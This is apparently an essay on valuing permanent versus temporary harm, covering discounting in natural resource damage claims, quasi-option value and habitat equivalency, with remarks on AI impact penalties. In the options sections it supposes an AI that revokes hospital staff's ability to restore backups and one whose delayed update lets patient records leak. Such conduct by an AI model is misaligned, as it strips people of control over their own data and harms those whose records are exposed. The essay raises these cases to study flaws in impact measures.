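The derivation also gives $\gamma$ a meaning outside the puzzles. Krakovna and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ on grids whose steps have no length in real time. If an office system takes one step per minute, the same value makes an eight-hour database outage, 480 steps, count as 0.992 of losing the database forever. An annual rate of 3% implies a factor of about 0.99999994 per minute, which makes the outage count as 0.000027 of a permanent loss, so about 37,000 such outages would equal one permanent loss. A designer who copies 0.99 from an earlier experiment therefore unintentionally sets how much a permanent loss counts relative to a temporary one. In general, if a step lasts $h$ years, the factor that matches an annual rate $r$ is $\gamma = (1+r)^{-h}$.

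### Who gains from a lower rate

A lower discount rate gives more weight to the future. In NOAA's marsh example, it raises both the losses and the gains, because all of them come in or after the base year. When the rate falls from 3% to 1%, the loss grows from 55.1 to 58.3 units and the gain per acre grows from 21.0 to 70.7. The gain grows much more because most of it comes later, so the polluter owes fewer acres.

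Many claims concern old damage. Trustees usually make the year of the claim the base year and compound past losses forward, as a bank adds interest to an overdue debt, so a lower rate shrinks the loss while still raising the gain from future restoration. *Discounting in Natural Resource Damage Assessment* (Horsch, Phaneuf and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which pollution ruins one acre from 1981 to 2021 and a restoration project then provides full services until 2061.

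| Discount rate | Loss per injured acre | Gain per restored acre | Acres owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.38 | 33.83 | 1.49 |
| 2% | 62.61 | 28.36 | 2.21 |
| 3% | 78.66 | 24.11 | 3.26 |
| 7% | 214.61 | 14.33 | 14.97 |
| 9% | 369.29 | 11.76 | 31.41 |

The choice of base year doesn't change the acres owed, because it multiplies the loss and the gain by the same number. A lower discount rate reduces the acres owed if the losses come earlier than the gains, on average. They usually do, since damage precedes restoration, so a lower rate usually benefits the polluter. It benefits the public when the damage outlasts the replacement. For example, if NOAA's marsh never recovered and the new marsh failed at the end of 2050, the polluter would owe, by the same arithmetic, 22.4 acres at 3% but 40.3 acres at 1%.

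### The dispute over 3%

The discount rate has come down over time. According to Horsch and colleagues, the Interior Department's 1986 rules referred to a government circular that set the rate at 10%, and the circular's 1992 version lowered it to 7%, roughly what private investments earned before tax. NOAA recommended 3% in 1996. In a 1999 technical paper, it supported that figure by citing the economy's growth rate, the interest on three-month US Treasury bills after inflation, and an economist's remark that he would be comfortable with 2 to 3%. Trustees have since settled hundreds of cases using the 3% rate.

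Interest rates no longer support this discount rate. Treasury bills returned an average of 0.93% a year after inflation between 1981 and 2021, and their return was negative in 15 of the last 20 years of that period. NOAA's *New Publication on Discounting in Natural Resource Damage Assessment* (2022) reports that the companies responsible for pollution have been arguing for a lower rate.

Horsch and colleagues argue for keeping the 3% rate. NOAA funded their paper, and three of the six authors are economists there. They object that a negative rate would mean the public would pay to wait longer for its marsh, which they find implausible. If Treasury bill rates can imply something so unlikely, they are a poor guide to how people value nature over time. Horsch and colleagues also borrow the "coerced loan" theory from lawsuits over private injuries. It treats the polluter as having forced the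 public to lend it money, so the polluter should pay the return that its willing lenders and investors get. For four industries that often face such claims, including mining and oil extraction, that return averaged 8.5% after inflation.

Although they find the coerced-loan theory the most reasonable option, they recommend 3% because it lies between the two approaches and both sides are used to it. This reasoning supports 3% as a convention, since the middle of a range depends on which rates are included. Surveys of economists give 3% some independent support, but less than they once did. A 2001 survey of over 2,100 economists found a median of 3% for long-term environmental projects, while a survey published in 2018 found 2% for long-term government projects. Horsch and colleagues say the best method would be to ask the affected public directly, but they know of no damage claim in which anyone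 has done so.

The coerced-loan theory is a poor fit for comparing permanent and temporary harm. Part of an investor's return is payment for the risk that the company will go bankrupt, which has nothing to do with how long a marsh stays dead. At a rate of 8.5%, losing a marsh forever would count as much as losing it for under 13 years. A higher rate gives more weight to old pollution but less to permanent damage in the future.

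*Discount Rates, Natural Resource Damages, and the Public Trust* (Tomasi, 2022), from the consulting firm Integral, criticizes the 3% rate too. Tomasi calculates that lowering the rate to 1% would cut a \$60 million claim for 50 years of past damage to \$22.5 million. But his main objection is that a rate from financial markets measures the wrong thing. He imagines someone who has three eggs to make breakfast for two and finds that two have gone bad. The next day, with a dozen eggs in the fridge, two extra eggs would not make up for the loss, because an egg matters less to someone who has plenty. If it would take three extra eggs to make up for it, the daily discount rate for eggs is 50%.

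In general, Tomasi writes the rate as the sum of two parts, which in slightly different notation are

$$r = \rho + \eta\, g.$$

Here $\rho$ is impatience, $g$ is the resource's growth rate, and $\eta$ measures how quickly an extra unit loses value as the resource becomes more plentiful. The market rate uses the growth of the whole economy for $g$. Tomasi argues that $g$ for a marsh should be the growth of marsh services, which is often negative. The discount rate can then be negative too.

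Tomasi, Bechard and Cooper (2025), in *Discounting in Damage Assessments for Ecological Injuries*, also object that the standard method ignores changes in population, although a marsh matters more if more people benefit from it. Their other objection is that the method weights people by when they were born, which they compare to weighting people by height. Trustees can respect a person's preference for a benefit this year over the same benefit next year. But compounding the losses of people born in 1900 forward to 2030 treats those losses as larger than identical losses in 2020.

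The example is an invented 100-acre site that provides nothing from 1900 to 2030, with a restoration project that lasts until 2140 and costs \$100,000 an acre. Under the standard method, the damages are \$474.9 million. Allowing for population growth cuts this to \$167.1 million, and removing the weights by birth date leaves about \$6 million. JD Supra's *Rethinking Discount Rates in Natural Resource Damage Assessment*, a summary of a related article from 2024, similarly reports that the discount rates now under discussion change the damages in one example by a factor of 30 to 50.

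The objection to weighting by birth date is strong, but its effect depends on when the loss occurs. A loss that began in 1900 and ends in 2030 is almost entirely in the past, so removing the weights helps the polluter. If the damage never ended, every future generation's loss would count in full, and the total would have no limit. How much the polluter owed would then depend on whether the replacement lasted as long as the damage. Tomasi and colleagues do not work through a case of permanent damage.

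Tomasi also proposes leaving out most losses from before about 1960 that do not involve visits to the site, partly because the public did not yet know what wetlands do and partly because the dead cannot enjoy the restoration. This proposal is harder to accept because, by the second reason, a polluter would benefit from delaying until the people it harmed had died.

### Resources that grow scarcer

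Tomasi's $g$ compares a resource with its own past. A second argument compares it with everything else that people can buy. As people grow richer they can have more television programmes, but nobody can manufacture more old-growth forest, so each remaining forest becomes more valuable relative to other goods. Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems*, propose that governments raise the value of ecosystem services each year by

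$$\xi\,(g_c - g_E),$$

where $g_c$ is the growth rate of income per person and $g_E$ is the growth rate of the ecosystem services. The factor $\xi$ is the percentage by which people will pay more for nature when their income rises by 1%. Drupp and colleagues set it to 1. That is a compromise between valuation studies, which suggest 0.4 to 0.8, and expert judgments that go as high as 2.

If incomes grow by 2% a year and nature holds steady, the value of a given service also rises by 2% a year. A discount rate of 2% cancels this rise, so every year of the coming century counts equally. The rising value increases the present value of a century of services by 131%. If nature declines as fast as an index of threatened species suggests, the increase is more than 180%.

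The adjustment works like a lower discount rate. For NOAA's marsh, a 2% annual rise in value lowers the effective rate from 3% to just under 1%, so the permanent loss weighs over 17 times as much as the temporary one instead of 6.2 times. If the services also declined by 1% a year, their value would rise by 3% a year, matching the discount rate, and a fixed yearly loss that never ended would have an infinite total.

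As marsh grows scarcer, polluters would owe fewer acres for a temporary injury. Habitat equivalency analysis measures both the damage and the replacement in marsh, and the replacement usually comes later, when marsh is worth more. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* makes a similar point about restoration in general. If a wetland's value is rising relative to that of roads and buildings, waiting years for it to recover may involve no loss of value. Growing scarcity is therefore a reason to take more care to avoid permanent harm, but it makes compensating for temporary harm less urgent.

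### The case against any discounting

Even a low discount rate greatly reduces the weight given to distant losses. *Valuing the Future and Discounting in Random Environments* compares two rates from a dispute over climate policy. A loss 100 years away counts for 25% of its size at Nicholas Stern's rate of 1.4%, but for only 2% at the 4% that William Nordhaus proposed.

Many philosophers think the date of a loss should make no difference. *Values in Time Discounting* traces this view through Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, who held that we should not care more or less about a benefit because it comes earlier or later. Derek Parfit thought a person may care less about their own distant future, because they will have less in common with the person they will be by then, but he did not extend this exception to society as a whole. *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* applies the principle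 to ecosystems and argues that when something exists matters no more than where it exists.

*The Environmental Impacts of the Coronavirus* raises the objection that people do not treat everyone alike. Rich countries spend less than 1% of their income on foreign aid, and a democracy has to work with its voters' preferences. The article concedes that what people do is not always what they should do. Its argument is stronger against expecting governments to adopt a zero rate than against the principle.

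If the rate $r$ is zero, $N$ is infinite, so the permanent loss of one square metre of marsh outweighs the loss of the whole marsh for ten thousand years. An AI system with this kind of penalty, such as undiscounted unreachability, would accept any number of repairable harms to avoid the smallest permanent one.

But someone who rejects discounting can still give permanent harm a finite weight, because few things would have lasted forever anyway. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that a storm or the rising sea would have destroyed the marsh without any spill. The expected loss shrinks by 1% a year, and the permanent loss adds up to 100 years' worth. The arithmetic is the same as for a discount factor of 0.99, but the 0.99 now comes from a forecast about the marsh rather than a judgment about whose losses count. The forecast differs from one resource to another. If a company would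 have deleted a database after five years, destroying it irreversibly today loses at most five years of use.

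## The value of keeping a choice open

Restoration accounting counts every year of service that a permanent loss takes away. An irreversible act can do more harm than that, because it also removes the chance to decide differently once people know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate article the same year, studied this extra harm. In the standard version of the problem, a planner must decide whether to develop a piece of wild land. Nobody can undo the development, and nobody yet knows how much the land would be worth undeveloped. If the planner will learn more later, the case for developing now is weaker than the expected costs and benefits suggest. Economists call the gain from keeping the choice open *quasi-option value*.

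### A two-period example

Suppose an act brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 50% chance of also causing damage of 34 in the second. The planner learns whether the act is harmful between the two periods. Assume no discounting.

| Choice | Result if harmless | Result if harmful | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | 20 | −14 | 3 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
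| Wait, then act only if harmless | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Act now, and undo it for 4 if harmful | 20 | 6 | 13 |

Waiting is worth 5, and acting now is worth only 3. A planner who compares only the first two rows will miss this and act, because 3 is more than 0. Acting now causes an expected 17 in damage and also gives up the 5 from waiting, so the total loss is 22, which is more than the benefit of 20.

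If the planner can undo the act at the start of the second period, ending the benefit but preventing the damage, acting now becomes the best choice as long as undoing the act costs less than 20. If undoing it costs between 20 and 24, the planner would still undo a harmful act, because leaving it in place would mean a loss of 24, but would have done better to wait. Above 24, the planner would not undo it, so the act is irreversible in practice.

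Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) separates quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, describe it as the value of information on condition that the planner has not yet acted. Let $u_0$ be the second-period result of leaving the land alone and $u_1$ the result of developing it. Quasi-option value is then

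$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(u_0,u_1)\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[u_0],\,\mathbb{E}[u_1]\big).$$

The first term is the expected result if the planner learns the truth before choosing, and the second is the result if the planner has to choose based on averages. In the example, $u_0$ is 0 and $u_1$ is either 10 or −24, so quasi-option value is $5 - 0 = 5$. This value can't be negative, because the planner can always ignore what it learns.

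The value of information in the decision as a whole is only 2, because a planner who will never learn the truth can still act now and expect 3. The planner should therefore pay at most 2 for a study. The *Quasi-option value* chapter of the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis uses that term for the smaller number. In this example, the smaller number also equals the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use for business investments. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes their option value from Hanemann's. Both numbers lead to the same decision if the planner applies them correctly, but adding the wrong one to a calculation gives the wrong answer.

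*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) treats the value of keeping a choice open as a shadow tax on acting. A planner who ignores future learning sees a gain of 3 from acting, and a tax of 5 turns it into a loss of 2. This tax is the closest equivalent in economics to an impact penalty. However, it only corrects the mistake of ignoring future learning, so a planner who has already compared all the rows of the table doesn't need it. An AI system that already plans for what it will learn would become too cautious if its designer added the tax.

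Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper applies the idea to a wild relative of maize that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and might help breeders produce a perennial crop. Its partly invented figures put the expected future benefits at \$3.11 billion for developing the land and \$0.76 billion for preserving it. Quasi-option value is \$0.33 billion, so even though these figures strongly favour development, the planner should wait unless developing now brings at least that much more in the first period than preservation does.

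There are few estimates from real cases, and they differ on whether the effect is large. The OECD chapter reports that in a study of Costa Rican forests, quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of what people would pay.

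### When waiting pays

In the two-period example, waiting is better only if the planner is likely enough to get reliable information before the delay does too much harm. If the planner learns the truth before the second period with probability $q$, waiting is worth $5q$, which exceeds 3 only if $q$ is above 60%. If the planner instead gets a test result that may be wrong, the test has to be right more than 88% of the time. If the delay itself does more than 2 units of harm, acting at once is better.

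Sometimes a planner can learn only by acting, just as an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development, but they think environmental questions rarely require it. Biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing it. The amount of development needed to learn also matters. If acting on a tenth of the land reveals the truth about the rest, the trial is worth 4.8 in the example, nearly as much as waiting for free information.

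More information can also make things worse when people's beliefs can trigger an irreversible collapse, according to *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026). For example, an accurate but worrying report might cause a bank to fail when it would have survived if its depositors had stayed calm. The formula above leaves out this possibility because it assumes that learning about the world doesn't change it.

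### The irreversible costs of precaution

Waiting can close off options too. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) considers pollution that builds up over time. A government that expects to learn more has reason to cut emissions now, because the damage is irreversible, but it also has reason to put off buying pollution-control equipment, because it can't recover the money if the equipment turns out to be useless.

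Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, finds that unrecoverable spending can matter more than irreversible damage. In one numerical example, the pollutant never decays, and it costs \$4 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. If the future stock is certain, the government should end emissions immediately. If the stock fluctuates randomly by about a million tons a year, the government should wait until it reaches 6.74 million tons. If the fluctuations are four times as large, it should wait until the stock reaches 16.21 million tons. Ending emissions commits the government to the whole cost, while a short delay adds only a little pollution. The result depends on Pindyck's assumption that none of the cost can be recovered, which he admits may be extreme. Still, Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*,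 say that the effect of sunk costs is often larger than the effect of irreversible damage.

Impact measures with an inaction baseline penalize irreversible harm caused by acting, but not harm caused by waiting. Suppose an AI system delays a security update because the update is hard to reverse, and an attacker uses the delay to copy patient records. The leak is permanent, but the system gets no penalty for it because the baseline assumes the system does nothing. The system accounts for the harm from delay only if the designer included it in the task reward.

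### When better information calls for less caution

Arrow and Fisher's result holds for an all-or-nothing choice, since future information is useful only to someone who hasn't yet acted. The effect of information is harder to determine when the choice is partial. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, models a planner who chooses an amount $x$ to keep in reserve, such as unpaved farmland. Let $J(x,\xi)$ be the best expected result when the planner has kept $x$ and assigns probabilities $\xi$ to the possible states of the world. Better future information leads the planner to keep more if the slope $\partial J/\partial x$ is convex in $\xi$, and less if it is concave. If the slope is neither, whether the planner keeps more or less depends on the information.

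The farmland passes this test, so a planner who expects to learn more should pave less of it now. Saving doesn't always pass. In Epstein's model, someone spreads their wealth over three periods and learns in the second what return their savings will earn. This information gives them a reason to save more, so that they can take advantage of a high return. But it also makes them better off later, which is a reason to spend more today. The second reason is stronger if relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to someone as they grow richer, is above 1. At exactly 1, the two reasons cancel out.

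Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that such reversals are special cases. In their simulations, the reversal comes from people's reluctance to shift spending between periods rather than from their dislike of risk, and they argue that the original effect still holds when a planner adds up benefits over time. Economists often assume risk aversion above 1, so the exception isn't unusual for household saving. It matters less for a typical AI system, which maximizes a discounted sum of rewards.

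Narain and colleagues also show that it can be unclear which choice is more flexible. In their example, a firm buys machines now and hires workers once it knows more about prices. Buying fewer machines leaves the firm with a wider range of possible output if workers can easily replace machines, but buying more does so if they can't. Counting the firm's remaining choices of machines or workers would not reveal this.

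### Whose options are preserved

Attainable utility and the future-tasks bonus also reward a system for preserving options, but they count what the system could still do. Quasi-option value counts what the people deciding could still choose, and only to the extent that they might learn something that changes their minds. If nobody will learn anything, or if one option is so bad that nobody would ever pick it, keeping the choice open has no quasi-option value. The AI penalties can be the same whether or not keeping the choice open has this value, which makes them wasteful in principle but means the designer doesn't have to predict what people will learn.

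The difference is more dangerous when the system controls the means of repair. Suppose an AI system manages a hospital's backups and revokes the staff's ability to restore files themselves. The system can still restore every file, so it has lost no attainable utility and can still do every future task. But if the staff decide that last week's changes were a mistake, they can only ask the system to restore the earlier files. An impact measure that also counts gains might penalise the lockout, but only if it makes the system's own goals easier to achieve.

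We can quantify the difference with the two-period example. Suppose undoing the act still subtracts 4 from the payoff, but only the system can undo it, and it does so on request with probability $p$. Acting now is then worth $3 + 10p$ to the people affected. This is 13 if they are certain the system will cooperate and 3, the same as for an irreversible act, if they are certain it won't. They should prefer to wait if $p$ is below 20%. The system's reachability penalty doesn't depend on $p$, because reachability assumes the best available policy.

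The measures can also penalize an action that gives people more options. If the system hands its only key to the staff, it is penalized for losing options even though the staff gain them. A designer could instead calculate reachability from the actions available to the staff, but this requires a model of what they know, what they can do and how long it would take them. Nayebi's separate utility for a working off switch directly protects one human option and leaves the others to the general penalty.

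### Rules that do not price permanence

Quasi-option value still puts a number on permanence, and that number depends on probabilities that may be little more than guesses. In the example, acting now is worth 3 if the chance of harm is 50%, but −3.8 if it is 70%. Some economists have therefore preferred rules that don't require a probability.

Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the *safe minimum standard* in the 1950s. It keeps a renewable resource above the level at which its decline would become irreversible. Richard Bishop's 1978 version allows an exception if the cost to society is unacceptably large. Suppose the damage of 34 would push a fish stock below its minimum. The standard then rules out acting before the truth is known, and a planner who counts quasi-option value would also wait. If the truth will never be known, the standard still rules out acting, and the planner gives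 up an expected gain of 3.

As a hard constraint on an AI system, the standard might forbid any action that leaves fewer than two intact copies of a record. The ordinary penalty would apply to all other actions. But almost every action has some chance of going wrong, so the designer has to limit the probability of a breach over the system's whole period of operation. A limit of 1% per action would allow a 63% chance of at least one breach over a hundred independent actions. The designer also has to decide how to apply Bishop's exception. Setting the unacceptable cost in advance would put a finite value on avoiding permanent loss. If the system has to ask a person instead, someone must be available to answer before the delay causes harm.

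*Strong sustainability* requires each generation to pass on its natural capital, such as forests, soils and fisheries, without counting factories or money as a substitute. Weak sustainability allows the substitution. For an AI system, the strong version would mean a separate constraint for each kind of thing,

$$k_i(t) \ge k_i(0) \quad \text{for every kind } i,$$

where $k_i(t)$ is the amount of kind $i$ at time $t$. No amount of task reward could make up for a shortfall. Nor could a surplus of one kind, so a system that drained a marsh could not settle the account by planting a forest. If every available action, including doing nothing, would reduce some kind, the constraints can't all hold, and the designer needs a further rule for choosing between the losses.

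What the constraint allows also depends heavily on what counts as a kind. If eggs are one kind, the omelette robot can cook as long as it restocks the fridge, but if each egg is its own kind, the robot can't cook at all. If all large grazing animals are one kind, the constraint would let a system replace the last Javan rhinoceroses with cattle.

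## When a replacement makes up for a loss

A rule that lets cattle replace rhinoceroses treats the two as equivalent. Any claim that a replacement makes up for a harm depends on a similar judgment. In NOAA's example, 2.62 acres of new marsh make up for the polluter's damage only if a year of service from the new marsh is worth as much as a year from the old one. When that assumption fails, trustees have to value the loss some other way, usually in money.

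### Conditions for an equal exchange

NOAA assumes that the public would accept one unit of service from the replacement for each unit it lost. The exchange is one-to-one in services but need not be in land. If an acre of new marsh grows half as much plant matter as an acre of the old one did, the polluter owes two acres for each acre lost. NOAA and Jones and DiPinto give these conditions for using the method:

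- *A common metric.* One indicator, or one index of several, captures any significant difference in the quantity and quality of services at the two sites.
- *Equal value per unit.* The replacement offers services of the same type and quality, and of comparable value.
- *Small changes.* Neither the damage nor the replacement is large enough to change what a unit of service is worth.
- *The same beneficiaries.* The people who value the replacement are the people who valued what was lost.

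Two marshes with the same plants can fail the second condition. In NOAA's example, a wetland's slope and vegetation determine how much sediment it *can* trap, but it traps little unless sediment washes in from nearby land. The benefit also depends on what lies downstream, since clean water is worth more to a shellfish bed than to a fast-moving river. A count of plant stems measures only the wetland's capacity to trap sediment.

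NOAA illustrates the third condition with Alaskan salmon. Another pound of salmon is worth much more after the catch has failed than in a year of plenty, so a method that counts every pound equally would undervalue a loss that causes a shortage. The replacement can also violate the condition. Jones and DiPinto report the economist Edward Barbier's concern that if trustees keep rebuilding the same habitat near the damage, the area may end up with more of it than people have much use for.

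The fourth condition is fairness. If a spill ruins a marsh beside one town and the polluter builds a new marsh beside another, the totals can balance while the first town gets nothing. Tomasi (2021) notes in *Considering EJ in NRDA Injury to Ecological Resources* that economists can easily give extra weight to disadvantaged groups when they have estimated what each person's loss is worth. Equivalency analysis does not produce these estimates.

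Trustees sometimes use the method even when the replacement differs in kind from what was lost. At Lavaca Bay in Texas, they accepted new marsh in exchange for contaminated seabed, at a ratio that experts supplied. In a Washington State case, they gave Chinook salmon habitat more weight than English sole habitat because the salmon is a threatened species. Jones and DiPinto describe two ways to set such ratios. One compares the habitats by the energy they produce at the same level of the food chain, which assumes that production represents every other service. The other relies on scientists, who can consider several services but whose judgment is harder for an outsider to check.

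### How the indicator changes the debt

NOAA's example uses grass shrimp as the indicator because local experts believe that shrimp numbers track many of the marsh's other services. NOAA notes that shrimp may not be a good indicator after every spill, and lists alternatives such as vegetation density and how much fish use the marsh.

The next table shows what the polluter would owe under other indicators. Only the first row is NOAA's. The other rows apply NOAA's formula to invented losses and keep the same figures for the new marsh.

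| Indicator | Initial loss | Years from start of recovery to baseline | Acres owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass shrimp | 50% | 8 | 2.62 |
| Plant cover, if most plants survive | 20% | 8 | 1.05 |
| Stem density, if most stems die | 80% | 8 | 4.20 |
| Nutrient cycling in the soil | 50% | 16 | 4.07 |

The oil and the marsh are the same in every row, yet the largest debt is four times the smallest. The last row reflects a real pattern. Jones and DiPinto note that plant cover on a salt marsh can recover fully while processes such as nutrient cycling lag well behind. According to a technical note from ERDC (2008), the research centre of the US Army Corps of Engineers, the most disputed step is choosing which service to replace, and the method cannot settle that choice.

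One solution is to pick the indicator that recovers last, though few damaged places have a species that fills this role. Pollution from the Blackbird copper mine in Idaho helped eliminate the salmon from Panther Creek. The trustees defined full service as the creek's estimated capacity of about 200 naturally spawning adults a year. Salmon can't return in those numbers until the water is clean, and the trustees expected the creek's other species to recover sooner, so a full run of salmon would imply that the rest had recovered too.

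### The critics and the trustees' answer

Dunford, Ginn and Desvousges (2004), in *The use of habitat equivalency analysis in natural resource damage assessments*, criticized the method on several grounds, which Jones and DiPinto summarize. The method assumes that a unit of service keeps the same value over time, although the loss and the replacement occur in different years. Its results are sensitive to the inputs. It also doesn't estimate what a restoration project is worth, so it can't show whether the benefits exceed the cost.

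Desvousges and Lutz wrote in *Compensatory Restoration* (2000) that the method needs "very restrictive assumptions" to keep money out of the calculation. They add that practitioners sometimes adjust other inputs to offset a broken assumption, and that nobody knows whether this leads to the right compensation. Desvousges, Gard and colleagues describe the method in *Habitat and Resource Equivalency Analysis* (2018) as a simplified alternative to a full ecosystem study, which would require much more data. Its inventors meant it for modest or short-lived injuries, and Desvousges and colleagues object that trustees now use it at large, complex sites.

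These critics have ties to the companies that pay. Desvousges ran a consultancy, Triangle Economic Research, and later a firm under his own name. In the early 1990s, Exxon funded his survey research with Dunford. His 2013 article *Habitat and Resource Equivalency Analyses in Resource Compensation and Restoration Decision Making*, written with a lawyer at Stoel Rives, argues that the method is useful only where it fully matches the applicable law. But the academic economists W. Douglass Shaw and Marta Wlodarz reached a similar conclusion in *Ecosystems, Ecological Restoration, and Economics* (2012). They argue that the one-to-one exchange sometimes fails and that trustees then need other ways to value the loss.

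Jones and DiPinto reply that the complaint about benefits is really about the law, which doesn't require a restoration project to be worth more than it costs. Measuring the benefits would also delay settlements and add to the cost of assessment, which the polluter pays. To defend the assumption of constant value, they cite Matt Zafonte and Steve Hampton, who work on such claims for California and found that the standard method gives an acceptable approximation under a fairly wide range of preferences and ecological conditions. This defence doesn't cover a large loss of something scarce, where the value of a unit changes most.

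The complaint about sensitivity is harder to answer, since the table above bears it out. The paper *Restoration Scaling Approaches to Addressing Ecological Injury*, by trustee agencies and their consultants, responds to it in effect, although it presents its method as an addition to the toolkit. The habitat-based resource equivalency method works out the debt separately for each of several species and then takes the largest. If $L_i$ is the discounted loss of indicator $i$, and $G_i$ is the discounted gain in that indicator from one acre of new habitat, the polluter owes

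$$P = \max_i \frac{L_i}{G_i}.$$

In an invented example, a ship collision oils 50 acres of marsh on the Gulf of Mexico. A new marsh is in place five years later and lasts 20 years.

| Indicator | Acres of new marsh needed |
|---|---|
| Plant growth above ground | 7.8 |
| Brown shrimp | 8.9 |
| White shrimp | 10.0 |
| Plant growth below ground | 10.8 |
| Gulf killifish, a small marsh fish | 14.9 |
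| Amphipods, tiny crustaceans | 21.1 |

The polluter owes 21.1 acres of new marsh. Baker and colleagues say that practitioners of the older method tend to average the indicators, which gives 12.25 acres. By the same figures, 12.25 acres would replace only 82% of the lost killifish and 58% of the lost amphipods. Killifish and amphipods suffer similar damage in the example, but replacing the amphipods takes more acres because a new marsh produces fewer of them.

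Taking the maximum means that a surplus of one species never cancels a shortage of another. It also prevents double-counting, because a second indicator of the same damage adds nothing to the total. But measuring another species can increase the debt and never reduce it, so trustees gain by measuring more species. The estimates also contain errors, so the highest of the six is likely to be too high. A polluter could object that 21.1 acres provide 2.7 times the above-ground plant growth that the spill destroyed.

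### Restoration cost or lost value

Equivalency analysis measures damages by the cost of building the replacement, as Hampton and Zafonte describe for California. An alternative is to measure lost value, the amount that the damaged resource was worth to people. Desvousges and Lutz point out that either amount can be the larger one. If a cheap project replaces a valuable service, the polluter pays less when damages are based on replacement cost.

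The Interior Department's 1986 rules required trustees to claim either the cost of restoring a resource or the value of its lost use, whichever was less. In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), the D.C. Circuit struck this rule down because Congress had intended restoration to be the basic measure. Industry could defend the rule on the ground that nobody spends \$5,000 to repair a car worth \$1,000, but the court imagined a spill that kills a colony of fur seals. The value of their use would be the price of their pelts, about \$15 each, however much it cost to restore the colony. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case, the court also rejected a requirement to use only market prices whenever they exist.

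The court did not deny that restoration can cost more than it is worth. *Natural Resource Damages*, an analysis of the ruling, explains that Congress preferred restoration because it doubted that anyone could measure a resource's true value. On this reading, the court might have accepted the "lesser of" rule if it had used the seals' true value, including their value to people who will never see them.

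Suppose that restoring a colony of 2,000 seals costs \$5 million, the public would pay \$20 million to have it back, and the pelts are worth \$30,000. The Interior Department's rule would charge \$30,000, the lesser of the pelts' value and the restoration cost. If the rule used the colony's full value to the public instead of the pelts' value, it would charge \$5 million. But if the public would pay only \$1 million, charging the restoration cost wastes \$4 million. Restoration cost is therefore a safer measure when estimates of value are likely to leave something out, but a more wasteful one when they are accurate.

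Trustees can still reject an absurdly expensive project, but the rules don't require them to. In 1996, the same court let the Department of the Interior leave out a ban on restoration whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the value of using the resource (*Kennecott Utah Copper Corp. v. Department of the Interior*, summarized in Environmental Law Reporter). In 2008, the department revised its rules to emphasize restoration over economic damages.

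### Asking people what they would pay

Economists usually infer values from behaviour. For example, they can estimate a beach's worth from how far people travel to reach it. This method misses people who care about a place but never visit, because they do nothing an economist can observe. Economists can instead ask them directly, a method called *contingent valuation*. A survey describes a public programme and its cost, and each person says whether they would pay. The National Academies' *Valuing Ecosystem Services* (2005) describes the next step, in which economists add up the most that each person would pay and compare the total with the programme's cost.

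After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the State of Alaska commissioned the best-known survey of this kind, which Richard Carson, Robert Mitchell and colleagues describe in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003). In 1991, interviewers visited 1,043 people in homes across the United States and showed them maps and photographs of the damage. They then described a plan for ships to escort tankers through Prince William Sound, which would prevent another spill of that size over the next ten years. Each person said whether they would vote for the plan if it meant a one-time tax on their household of a given amount, between \$10 and \$120, and then answered again for a higher or lower amount.

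The median household was willing to pay about \$31, or \$2.8 billion across roughly 91 million households. In the same year, Exxon settled the governments' civil claims for \$900 million. A settlement reflects the risks of a trial for both sides, so the smaller sum is weak evidence that the survey was wrong.

The survey asked what people would pay to avoid a future spill, although the law dealt with compensation for a past one. People usually demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. A survey on compensation should arguably ask for the larger figure, but people tend to give unrealistic answers when asked how much money they would accept.

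In 1993, a NOAA-appointed panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that such surveys can be reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point. It set demanding standards, under which surveys should interview people in person, frame the question as a vote on a tax, remind people of what else they could buy, and ask what they would pay rather than what they would accept. Desvousges and Lutz list the panel's warning signs, including a low response rate, people who don't believe the programme would work, and answers that vary too little with the size of the damage.

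Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman rejected the method altogether in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994). They argue that the answers don't measure preferences for the thing described. People may instead be expressing general approval of a good cause, or enjoying the feeling of having supported one. To test this, they propose checking whether the answers add up. The amount people would pay to save one lake, plus the amount they would pay to save a second once the first is safe, should equal the amount they would pay to save both. In surveys, the sum tends to be much larger than the amount for both. They conclude that courts would do better to rely on experts. Exxon sponsored the 1992 conference where economists presented much of this research, but anyone can run the check because it only requires arithmetic.

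Critics also doubt that people would do what they say they would. Studying a claim over Wisconsin's Fox River, Desvousges and two colleagues found that models based on anglers' stated choices predicted they would drive about 150 miles to avoid places with a warning against eating the fish, while models based on actual trips predicted less than 20 miles.

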